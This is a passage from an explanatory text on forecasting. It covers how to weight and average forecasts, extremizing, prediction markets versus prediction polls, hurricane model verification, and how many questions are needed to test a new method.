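It would take even longer, about 245 elections, to show clearly that the best weights' advantage over equal weights was not due to chance, because that advantage is so small compared with the ordinary variation in errors. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) similarly finds that, for combinations in general, two sets of weights must be "surprisingly disparate" before their accuracy differs meaningfully.

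Estimation error may not be the whole explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes two others. One is that the world changes, so weights fitted to past data become outdated. The other is that all the methods may be weak, in which case the best weights are close to equal.

Unequal weights are most useful when the methods differ widely in accuracy, the record is long and the differences persist. They can also work when the forecaster has fewer quantities to estimate. A common simplification, described in the software documentation *Bates/Granger (1969) Forecast Combination Approach*, ignores correlations and weights each method by the inverse of its average squared error. In the election example, this gives A a weight of 61%. That is not the best weight, but with ten past elections the typical error would be about 3.86 points, lower than with equal weights. *The Combination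 of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) tested five ways of estimating weights, and two beat the simple average.

Weights can also come from something other than past errors. In the Good Judgment Project's first year, forecasters rated their own expertise on each question. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, report that weighting people by these ratings improved the combined forecasts. (Prediction markets reweight forecasters in another way, because traders who have made money can place larger bets.)

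### Forecasting competitions and hurricane tracks

The M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, test many methods on the same large collections of time series, such as monthly sales. In the fourth, M4, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018).

The winner, however, was a hybrid that combined statistical and machine-learning features in one model. INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models* reports that it did nearly 10% better than a benchmark that averaged three standard methods. Averaging was therefore a good default, but a single well-designed method could still beat it.

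The next competition, M5, used 42,840 sales series from a large retailer. *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) reports that only 7.5% of the teams beat the best benchmark, a simple method that the organisers could run automatically. This result concerns complexity rather than averaging, but it is another reason to distrust an elaborate method until it has beaten a simple one. Entrants in both competitions forecast quantities, not probabilities of single events, so the gains may differ in size on geopolitical questions.

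Hurricane forecasters have been averaging weather models for years, and they call these averages consensus models. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods available to the US National Hurricane Center by skill, the percentage by which a method reduces the error of a simple baseline. For Atlantic storm tracks from 2023 to 2025, the European model was the best individual model, but it had about 5% less skill than the leading consensus models at most lead times.

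One of those leaders, TVCA, is a simple average. Another, HCCA, weights models by past performance and corrects their biases. The two had about the same skill over the three years, though TVCA was slightly better at long lead times. The combination puzzle therefore appears even in weather forecasting, where records are long. In 2025 alone, HCCA did clearly better.

The table shows average errors in 2025, in nautical miles. All the methods are scored on the same forecasts.

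| Atlantic track forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| HCCA (weighted consensus) | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| TVCA (simple consensus) | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 189.7 |
| European model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| US global model (GFS) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |

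Google DeepMind's AI model beat both consensus models for forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. At 48 hours, its error was 31% smaller than the simple consensus's. This result counts against averaging the established models, but not against averaging in general, because the AI model's forecast is itself an average of many runs.

At 120 hours the European model also beat the simple consensus. The GFS error at that range was about twice the European model's, and a simple average gives every model the same weight, even one that is performing terribly that season.

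### Asking the same person twice

Someone who works alone can try averaging several of their own estimates. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with eight general-knowledge questions. As *Measuring the crowd within again* describes, they asked participants, without warning, for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. On average, the mean of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and waiting three weeks increased the gain.

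Dialectical bootstrapping, described earlier, may give the benefit without the wait. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events and told half of them to use the technique, while the others gave a second estimate without it.

| Average the first estimate with | Reduction in error | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A plain second estimate | 0.3% | 7.9% |
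| A second estimate after considering why the first was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student's estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Another student's opinion improved accuracy nearly twice as much as a student's own careful second opinion. The instructions for forming a second opinion also made about a quarter of the students who followed them less accurate.

It is doubtful that the instructions caused the gain. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, White and Antonakis reanalysed the data with other measures, and the advantage over plain repetition disappeared. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended their original measure in *The Crowd Within and the Benefits of Dialectical Bootstrapping*. For *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) ran a new experiment in which 285 people estimated facts about animals, such as their lifespans. Averaging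 improved on the first estimate for only 52% to 54% of the items, and the instructions had no clear advantage over plain repetition on that measure.

In the largest test, visitors to a Dutch casino chain made 1.2 million guesses over three years about how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) found that averaging five or even ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging single guesses from two people.

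After allowing for learning, van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that the variance of people's lasting individual biases was about twice that of the random noise in their guesses, which implies a correlation of about 0.67 between one person's guesses. Averaging even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would therefore remove only about a third of this combined variance, while averaging one guess each from two people would remove half. Neither method removes an error that the whole crowd shares.

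In the casino data, averaging a player's first two guesses helped more when the player waited between them. The correlation between the guesses fell from over 0.8 when players made them together to about 0.5 when several weeks had passed, and the gain from averaging rose from 16–18% to about 30%. However, players chose when to guess again, and van Dolder and van den Assem note that a replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment found no benefit from delay.

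Skilled forecasters may gain least from this technique. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people trained to estimate the number of stars on a screen became so consistent that averaging their own answers no longer helped, though averaging them with other people's still did. The same could happen to someone who has learned to start every forecast from the same base rate.

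### Mean, median and log-odds

A forecaster averaging probabilities also has to decide which kind of average to use. Suppose five methods give an event chances of 55%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 99%. The mean is 75.8% and the median, the middle value, is 75%. A third option is to average the log-odds. The forecaster converts each probability to odds, takes the logarithm, averages the results and converts back:

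$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives 84%. The 99% forecast has much more influence here because it means odds of 99 to 1, while 80% means 4 to 1.

| Combination rule | With a highest forecast of 99% | With a highest forecast of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Median | 75% | 75% |
| Mean of log-odds | 84% | 89% |

The mean hardly changes if one method gives 99.9% instead of 99%, although the chance of failure is ten times lower. Averaging log-odds gives more weight to that difference, which is useful if the method with the most extreme forecast has a record that justifies it. If it doesn't, its forecast can distort the average, and a forecast of 100% would make the result 100% whatever the other methods gave. To limit this, a forecaster can cap inputs at, for example, 2% and 98% before averaging. The median is the safest choice when one method may have failed completely, but it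 ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle.

The same choice arises with quantities. In the casino's 2015 contest, the glass held 22,186 objects. The ordinary mean of the guesses was 224,278, about ten times the true number, because a few people guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean, which averages logarithms, was 41,278, nearly twice the true number.

### Extremizing

An average of good forecasts can be too cautious. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and three analysts each have an independent piece of evidence that is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. Each analyst correctly forecasts 60%, so their average is also 60%. But someone with all three pieces of evidence would put the odds at 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

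Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%. The usual formula is

$$t(p)=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

which multiplies the log-odds by $a$. In the example, $a=3$ turns 60% into exactly the right 77%. If the analysts had all read the same report, though, they would have only one piece of evidence between them. The right answer would then be 60%, and the right value of $a$ would be 1.

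Baron and colleagues give a second reason to extremize. A forecast that should be 99% can be too low by a lot but too high by only one point, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. They don't affect the median in the same way, so it should need less extremizing. The team tested these ideas on 80 two-option questions from the Good Judgment Project's first year, dividing forecasters by self-rated expertise.

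| Forecasts combined | Best value of $a$ | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Higher expertise, mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| Higher expertise, median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Lower expertise, mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Lower expertise, median | 2.34 | 17% |

The pattern fits both explanations. People who considered themselves less expert presumably thought they were missing more information, so they were more cautious and their average needed a larger correction.

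The size of the gains is less trustworthy, because Baron and colleagues chose each $a$ to give the best score on the same questions they used to measure the improvement. They also left out one question as a near miss and another as misleading. The mean for the misleading question was on the wrong side of 50%, where extremizing makes a forecast worse.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a related method that averages log-odds and then extremizes the result, moving it further from 50%. The method has only one adjustable number, so it is less likely to fit noise in the data. On forecasts from more than 1,300 people, it beat several widely used ways of combining probabilities.

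Extremizing backfires when the contributors share most of their information. The forecasts of 85% and 91% for Cindy Hyde-Smith in Mississippi average 88%, which extremizing with $a=2.5$ would raise to 99%. But two forecasts that draw on similar polls and the same political history should not make anyone much more confident than one. Teammates who discuss every question also share information, so their average needs less extremizing than that of strangers. If the contributors are overconfident, the best $a$ may even be below 1, and Baron and colleagues have found such cases.

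Moving an average away from 50% can also shift it the wrong way. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that forecasters should move it away from the base rate instead. Suppose the base rate is 10% and three analysts with separate evidence each say 20%. All three have found different reasons to think the event is more likely than usual, and their combined evidence implies 56%. The standard formula with $a=2.5$ would instead lower 20% to 3%. The paper's method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset, and did so much more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

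A forecaster with little data can start with $a=1$, which leaves the average unchanged. If events that the average puts at 70% keep happening 85% of the time, the record supports a larger value of $a$. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that without such evidence, extremizing just adds another number for the forecaster to choose.

### Adding, dropping and reweighting methods

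Before adding a method, a forecaster should ask what it uses that the others don't. The forecaster should then compare the methods' errors only on questions that all of them answered, since a method that skips hard questions will look better than it is. The hurricane comparisons follow this rule and exclude models that were available less than two-thirds of the time.

Adding a less accurate method can still improve a forecast. In the election example, where A typically missed by 4 points and B by 5, an equal average beats A alone as long as the correlation between their errors is below about 0.58. Between 0.58 and 0.8, B helps only if it gets less weight than A, and the possible gain is so small that dropping B is usually simpler. Above 0.8, the forecaster should drop B.

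One bad year is not enough reason to drop a method, because the worst performer in any year has usually been unlucky as well as weak. The case for dropping a method is stronger when its errors stay large and closely follow those of a better method, or when something it depends on has changed, such as a pollster replacing telephone interviews with an online panel. Writing down the rule for dropping methods before looking at the scores helps a forecaster avoid keeping a favourite through three bad years while discarding a rival after one.

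The National Hurricane Center reviews which models to include in its consensus before each season. Other forecasters can similarly change their weights only once a year, or after every 50 or 100 resolved questions, as with calibration corrections. Forecasters with a short record would also be sensible to move only part of the way from equal weights to the estimated ones. In the election example, this did better than using either equal or fully estimated weights.

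### When methods disagree

Some forecasters object that averaging hides disagreements about how the world works. Suppose one model assumes that a central bank responds mainly to inflation and gives a rate cut a 10% chance, while another assumes that it responds mainly to unemployment and gives 90%. The average of 50% fits neither model's account of the bank, and a forecaster who reports only that number leaves out the most useful finding, that the forecast depends on the bank's priorities. Averaging may also delay the discovery that one model is right.

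On any one question, the Brier score of the average equals the methods' average score minus the variance of their forecasts. Whichever way the bank decides, one model scores 0.01 and the other 0.81, for an average of 0.41, while the 50% forecast scores 0.25. Averaging therefore protects a forecaster who can't tell which model is right, but a forecaster who could have known gets 0.25 instead of 0.01.

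Large disagreements are also the easiest to settle. If the bank cuts rates, that single decision is 9 to 1 evidence for the second model. It would take much longer to tell which model is better if they gave 45% and 55%, but averaging them in the meantime loses almost no accuracy. The wait for evidence is a serious problem mainly when methods disagree sharply about events that resolve rarely or far in the future. Forecasters can then look for earlier events on which the methods also disagree, such as how the bank's members vote at the next meeting.

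To benefit from this, the forecaster has to save and score each method's forecasts separately, even when publishing only the average. Forecasts that are far apart are also worth publishing separately, along with the assumption on which the methods differ.

The 2025 hurricane season tested this objection. In November, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported an early analysis by James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster at the National Hurricane Center. In his analysis, DeepMind's model was the most accurate for both track and intensity in the Atlantic and the Pacific, ahead of even the corrected consensus models. Someone who relied only on an average of the older models would have missed a large improvement.

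But switching entirely to DeepMind's model would also have been a mistake for some forecasts. In the final figures from Cangialosi and colleagues, HCCA beat it on the intensity of eastern Pacific storms at every lead time. Even for Atlantic tracks, the old, simple consensus could have been useful. At 48 hours, its typical error was about 60 miles, compared with about 41 for DeepMind's model. If these figures are a fair guide to the error variances, an equal average of the two would beat DeepMind's model alone only if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.31. On the same assumption, an average that gave the consensus less weight could help at any correlation below about 0.69.

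## Prediction markets as a way of reweighting forecasters

A prediction market weights traders' methods by how much money they bet, so nobody has to choose the weights, as someone averaging several methods would. Traders whose methods work make money and can place larger bets, which move the price more, while traders whose methods fail lose money and influence. The price can therefore become more accurate even if no trader changes their method.

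### How money sets the weights

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out how this happens in an idealised market. They assume that every trader follows the Kelly rule, a betting formula that makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. A trader who gives an event probability $p$ when the price is $p_m$ spends this fraction of their wealth on contracts that pay $1 if it happens:

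$$f=\frac{p-p_m}{1-p_m}$$

If $p$ is below the price, the trader instead bets $(p_m-p)/p_m$ of their wealth against the event.

Suppose two traders have $100 each, and one believes 80% while the other believes 60%. At a price of 70 cents, the first spends a third of their money, $33.33, on the event. The second spends a seventh, $14.29, on the opposite contracts, which cost 30 cents. Each buys 47.6 contracts, so the bets match and the market settles at 70%. In general, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by $w_i$, each trader's share of the money:

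$$p_m=\sum_i w_i p_i$$

If the event happens, the first trader has $114.29 and the second has $85.71, or 57.1% and 42.9% of the money. If they repeat their forecasts of 80% and 60% for the next event, its price will be 0.571 × 80% + 0.429 × 60% = 71.4%. If the first event does not happen, the next price will be 66.7%.

The new shares match the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence. Someone who thought the two traders were equally likely to be right, and then saw the event happen, would put the probability that the first trader is right at 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.7 = 57.1%.

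In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 traders equal wealth and fixed, random beliefs about the probability of an event. The traders bet repeatedly on the event, whose true probability was 50%. After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times, and the richest traders were those who put its probability at roughly two-thirds. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened, even though no trader's beliefs had changed.

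The model also limits how much worse the price can be than the best trader. The limit applies to log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. If $L$ is the price's total loss over all questions, and $L_i$ is the total loss of a trader who started with share $w_i$ of the money, then

$$L\le L_i+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

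If two traders start with equal wealth, the market price's total log loss can exceed the better trader's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however many questions they bet on. A trader who forecasts better than the price gains money, and their share of the total grows from $w_i$ to $w_i e^{L-L_i}$, where $L$ is the price's total log loss and $L_i$ is the trader's. This share can't exceed 1, so $L-L_i$ is at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, which equals ln 2 when each trader starts with half the money.

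### Where the model fails

The guarantee is weak when there are few questions. With 1,000 equally rich traders, the price's total extra loss could be as high as 6.9. That is negligible when spread over 1,000 questions, but over ten it is 0.69 per question, which equals the entire loss from answering 50% every time. The price may do far better than this worst case, but money moves slowly between traders whose beliefs are fairly close. If events like those in the example happen 80% of the time, the 80% trader will typically need about 24 questions to collect 90% of the money.

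Traders with good methods can also lose their influence by betting too much. If the 80% trader staked everything on each question, they would have only an 11% chance of having any money left after ten questions, even if their beliefs were exactly right. Betting too little also reduces a trader's influence, but less severely. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a Kelly bettor may become richer than someone with a better forecasting record who bets by another rule.

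The proof also assumes that no money enters the market. In a real market, a trader with a high salary can replace their losses and keep moving the price with a bad method. New traders also arrive, often when there is news. *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (Brown, Reade and Vaughan Williams, 2018) reports that trading in US election contracts on the Intrade exchange jumped when new opinion polls came out. Some of the traders who join at such times are inexperienced, so a price can be a worse guide just after major news than a little later.

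When conditions change, past winners can keep weight they no longer deserve. Suppose the true rate has been 80% for 100 questions, so that the 60% trader typically has only about 0.01% of the money left and the 80% trader has the rest. If the rate then falls to 60%, the two traders will need about 87 more questions to become equally rich again, and until then the price will be too high.

Cautious betting reduces this problem. Many traders stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, which has the same effect as moving their belief towards the market price and then betting the full amount. When the simulated traders bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price behaved as if recent outcomes counted for more, with an outcome from 17 rounds earlier having about half the weight of the latest one. This extra weight on recent outcomes would help after a change in conditions, but the true probability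 in the simulation stayed at 50%, so it only made the price more erratic.

### Markets against prediction polls

A forecaster can also reweight people without a market, by asking them for probabilities, scoring the answers and combining them with a formula. Researchers call this a prediction poll. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) describes a randomized experiment in which the Good Judgment Project compared the two approaches, with more than 2,400 people and 261 events. Some participants traded in a market that ranked them by earnings. The others gave probabilities, alone or in teams, and the project ranked them by Brier score. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* adds that the teams had up to 15 members, that each of the two seasons lasted ten months and that the comparison left out superforecasters.

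In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, says in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the reduction in error was 10–20% and that about twenty questions were enough to usefully identify better forecasters.

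The traders worked alone, so teamwork may explain part of why the polls were more accurate. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed that difference by taking both kinds of forecast from the same people. They asked 535 traders to state a probability every time they placed an order, then compared the market's prices on 113 yes-or-no questions with combinations of those probabilities. The scores are on the project's scale, which doubles the ordinary Brier score.

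| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on accurate people | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the extremized beliefs | 0.210 |

Nearly all the improvement in the accuracy of the combined beliefs came from discarding old answers and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. The best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. A market does something similar when traders place new orders and good traders grow richer. Once the formula for combining beliefs did this too, the market price was no longer more accurate. The researchers had set the formula using data from an earlier year, not the questions used to test it.

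The traders' final beliefs were not significantly more accurate than the market price, but the average of the two was, and it beat the price on 85% of the questions. The traders evidently knew things that their trades had not fully incorporated into the price. However, they could see the price when they stated their beliefs, so the result does not show that a questionnaire would be as accurate without a market.

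Part of the market's disadvantage in the 2017 study came from how people traded. It was a continuous double auction, in which every buyer needs a seller, so questions with few traders can have stale prices. The alternative is an automated market maker that always offers a price. The version that Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, tested sets the price of "yes" from the contracts traded so far:

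$$\text{price}=\frac{e^{q_{yes}/b}}{e^{q_{yes}/b}+e^{q_{no}/b}}$$

Here $q_{yes}$ and $q_{no}$ are the numbers of contracts that traders have bought on each side, and $b$ controls how far a purchase moves the price. With the project's setting of $b=250$, buying 100 "yes" contracts in a new market raises the price from 50% to about 60%. The researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to the two kinds of market. Over 147 questions, the automated version scored 0.211 and the auction 0.245. The auction did worst on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened.

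In the tournament's fourth year, they compared automated markets with team polls, using both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters on the same 136 questions:

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Automated market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls, weighted and extremized | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The polls' lead over the markets was small enough to be chance, but the superforecasters' lead was too large for that. As a crowd, they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, though they were no better calibrated. Even two teams of them, with 24 to 28 people in total, beat the 430 ordinary poll forecasters. The choice of people therefore mattered more than the choice between a market and a poll. Selecting the top 2% is an extreme form of reweighting, because it gives everyone else a weight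 of zero.

The researchers also gave the polls an advantage by extremizing them but not the market prices. When they applied the same correction to the superforecasters' market, using a setting that also suited the previous year's prices, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161 and nearly matched that of the polls. Market prices may need this correction because of the market maker's formula. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi note in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* that pushing a price towards 0% or 100% becomes increasingly expensive, so traders with little money may leave unlikely events overpriced.

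Critics of the Good Judgment experiments also object that the traders used play money. Strijbis and colleagues ran a real-money market on geopolitical events in 2023 and 2024, with about 300 traders at a time and €10 of starting capital each. They compared it with forecasts of similar events on two polling platforms, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. The market scored 0.046 on the ordinary Brier scale, and the polls scored 0.073.

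Almost 90% of the market's advantage over the polls comes from six forecasts about a single presidential election in Argentina. Without them, the market scores 0.018 and the polls 0.022. The researchers also acknowledge that the questions and deadlines did not always match. The study is evidence that a small real-money market can be accurate, but it provides very little support for the claim that such a market is more accurate than a poll.

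Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has a commercial interest in the opposite result. Its *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares its superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks, and reports scores of 0.135 for the superforecasters and 0.159 for Polymarket. Central banks often respond to the same economic news, so these are fewer than 25 independent tests. According to AI Impacts, the project's combined forecasts had earlier beaten an internal market of US intelligence analysts by 25–30%, but the two sides differed in both people and method.

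Markets may have little room to improve on simpler methods in some fields. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010) examined thousands of sporting and film events and found only a small advantage for markets. Two or three pieces of information provided nearly all the predictive power, so traders had little scattered knowledge left to add.

### What a trader learns from profit

Profit gives traders frequent feedback, but it is a poor measure of a forecasting method because it depends on how the forecast compares with the price. A perfectly accurate trader earns nothing when market prices are also perfectly accurate, and a trader with a mediocre method can profit by trading against people with worse ones.

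Profit can hide serious overconfidence. Suppose each event in a group has a true chance of 70% and a price of 50 cents, and a trader who believes the chance is 95% buys one contract on each. The trader makes an average of 20 cents per contract, yet their expected Brier score is 0.27, worse than the 0.25 they would get by using the price as their forecast. Their profit reflects their correct judgment that the price was too low, but doesn't show that they badly overestimated how much too low it was.

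Timing also affects profit. In an example from a Santa Fe Institute course, a trader buys a contract on a candidate for the 2024 Republican nomination at 9 cents and can sell it at a profit if the price rises to 15 cents, even if the candidate later loses. The trader may have judged the candidate's chances well, or may only have guessed what other traders would do next.

A few large bets can outweigh many small ones. A trader who wins nine $10 bets at even odds and loses one $100 bet is down $10, despite being right nine times out of ten. Bet size could in principle reflect knowledge, but Atanasov writes in Scientific American that traders often misjudge when to bet heavily.

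Profit and accuracy were only loosely connected in the Good Judgment data. Dana and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between traders' earnings and the accuracy of their stated beliefs, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. In 16% of orders, traders accepted a price that would lose them money on average if their stated belief was right. This was more common when they were closing a position (28%) than opening one (13%), perhaps because they wanted to lock in a gain.

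Earnings also predicted the following year's performance less reliably than poll scores did. Among ordinary forecasters, Atanasov and colleagues found that rankings in successive seasons had a correlation of 0.20 in markets and 0.38 in polls. The very top of the market ranking was more informative, since traders who became superforecasters through their earnings were later about as accurate in polls as those who had qualified through Brier scores.

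Prices are even less useful for a post-mortem. A rise from 40 to 60 cents might mean that many traders read the same report, that one rich trader changed their mind or that people were copying each other. A trader needs the same kind of notes as other forecasters, plus the price and size of each bet. They can then score their own probabilities and the market prices on the same questions. If the prices score better but the trader still makes money, the profit may come from timing, bet sizes or betting on the right side of an inaccurate price, and making larger bets would be risky.

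To use such a record, Beygelzimer and colleagues propose that the trader treat their own method and the market as two forecasters and shift weight towards whichever does better. Suppose the trader starts with equal weights, their own forecast is 80% and the price is 70%. They bet as if they believed 75%. If the event happens, Bayes' rule raises the weight on their own method to 53%, and if it doesn't, the weight falls to 40%. In the model, a trader who starts with equal weights can never lose more than half their money, however bad their own method is.

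Most people should probably expect the weight on their own method to fall. In ProbabilitySports, an online prediction contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues cite, the plain average of everyone's forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. But if all traders adopted the price as their belief, nobody would have a reason to trade, and the price would never reflect new information.

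## Testing a new method before relying on it

A forecaster can test whether a revised method is better by answering every question with both the old method and the new one, then comparing the two scores on each question. The differences vary a lot, so the worse method can easily score better over a small number of questions.

Suppose the differences have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 0.15. That is about what to expect from two methods that score around 0.16 and typically give probabilities 19 points apart. To detect a true gain of $\delta$, the forecaster needs this many questions:

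$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The 1.96 limits false alarms, so that someone comparing two equally good methods will declare a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. For a gain of 0.01,

$$n=\frac{7.84\times 0.0225}{0.0001}\approx 1{,}800$$

A gain of 0.01 is realistic. The Good Judgment Project's training improved scores by at least 6% in every year of the tournament, which is about 0.01 for someone who scores 0.16.

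| Test for a gain of 0.01 | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Both methods answer the same unrelated questions | 1,800 |
| The same, but questions come in groups of four whose score differences have a correlation of 0.3 | 3,400 |
| The same, but the four differences in each group are identical | 7,100 |
| Each method answers different questions | 9,000 for each method |

Pairing the methods on the same questions helps because a surprising outcome usually worsens both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that effect. A forecaster who correctly gives an event an 80% chance gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, a standard deviation of 0.24. When the methods answer different questions, the luck in both scores remains in the comparison. Related questions make the comparison less precise. If the score differences within each group of $m$ questions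 have correlation $r$, the forecaster needs $1+(m-1)r$ times as many questions as if they were independent.

A forecaster who answers 100 unrelated questions in a year has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.042, about a quarter of a score of 0.16. Few changes help that much. Detecting a gain of 0.01 with the same reliability would take almost 18 years at that rate. After one year, the forecaster has about a 10% chance of detecting it and a 25% chance of seeing the better method score worse. A significant result after one year would also overstate the gain, because the measured gain must be at least 0.029, about three times the true one, to count as significant.

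The forecaster still has to use some method next year. The 5% rule suits researchers who want to avoid publishing false findings, but a forecaster choosing between two methods that take equal work can reasonably pick the one with the better score. Switching to a method that doubles the work needs stronger evidence.

### How weather services do it

A service that forecasts rain for 100 towns could collect 1,800 forecasts in 18 days. But the towns share weather, and if each day's 100 forecasts are worth only five independent ones, a test that needs 1,800 independent forecasts would take about a year. That is still short enough to run a test before every major change.

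The first step is to score a method against a simple baseline. Meteorologists use climatology, the long-run average for the place and date, and persistence, which assumes that present conditions will continue. They then calculate the method's skill against this baseline:

$$\text{skill}=100\times\frac{e_{\text{baseline}}-e_{\text{forecast}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The same formula works for Brier scores. If 40% of the events happen, giving every question a 40% chance scores 0.24, so a forecaster who scores 0.16 has a skill of 33%. Negative skill means the forecaster would have done better by giving the base rate for every question.

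The next step is a hindcast, a test on past weather using only the information available beforehand. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes one for WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's hurricane model. The developers trained the model on data up to 2021 and used 2022 to settle every design choice. They then froze the design and tested the model on the storms of 2023 and 2024, retraining it for each test year on data up to the end of the previous year.

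The test also had to allow for the delay in the model's forecasts, which arrive about six and a half hours after the observation time they start from. It therefore used forecasts started six hours earlier, adjusted to the storm's latest position. Otherwise, the model would have had fresher data in the test than it could have in use.

Five days ahead, the AI model's forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the European weather centre's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. The ensemble's average error was 230 km at about 3.75 days, so the AI model was as accurate roughly 30 hours further ahead.

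Alet and colleagues put the average gain for track, strength and size at a day or more, which they equate to the previous decade of progress. Before AI, it therefore took about ten years for three-day forecasts to become as good as two-day forecasts had been. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) bases the comparison on trends over the last 20 years. Better testing contributed to those trends by helping services choose which changes to keep, but models and observations also improved.

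After a successful hindcast, a service runs the new model beside the old one in real time. The outcomes can't influence the forecasts because nobody knows them yet, and the trial also exposes practical faults such as late data and missed runs. A referee in the paper's *Peer Review File* had independently tested live forecasts and called them "significantly harder" than standard machine-learning evaluations, though DeepMind's model still beat existing ones at forecasting storm strength. The service adopts the new model only after the side-by-side trial, and continues to score its forecasts afterwards.

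### The National Hurricane Center

Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the storm's position and maximum wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff reconstruct what each storm did and publish the errors of their own forecasts and of the models they consulted.

The center's baseline for track, CLIPER5, uses a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. For Atlantic storms in 2025, Cangialosi and colleagues report that the official two-day forecast missed by an average of 53 nautical miles, compared with 191 for CLIPER5, a skill of 72%. A similar baseline exists for intensity, the storm's maximum wind speed.

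In 2025 the official five-day intensity forecasts for the Atlantic improved relative to the baseline, even though their error rose to 20.4 knots from 13.6 over the previous five years. The baseline's error rose more, from 19.9 knots to 37.8, so the official forecasts' skill increased from 32% to 46%. The storms had been unusually hard to predict, partly because so many strengthened rapidly. A forecaster who blames hard questions for a bad year can check that explanation in the same way, by seeing whether a plain base-rate forecast also did worse.

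Critics say these baselines measure difficulty badly and would prefer an average of several models. In an unpublished study of 1990–2009, the center found that CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors one day ahead, but 23% five days ahead. The adjustment is therefore rough at long range, and Cangialosi and colleagues warn against relying on it for a single storm.

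Verification also changes later forecasts. The center draws a cone around each predicted track, sized so that two-thirds of the past five years' errors would fall inside. It recalculates the cone every year, and for 2026 the cone's two-day circle in the Atlantic shrank by 8%. The records also show that from 2023 to 2025, the center's seven-day probabilities that a new storm would form were too low over most of their range in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Because this error lasted three years and appeared in both oceans, it is a good candidate for recalibration.

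### Adopting AI models

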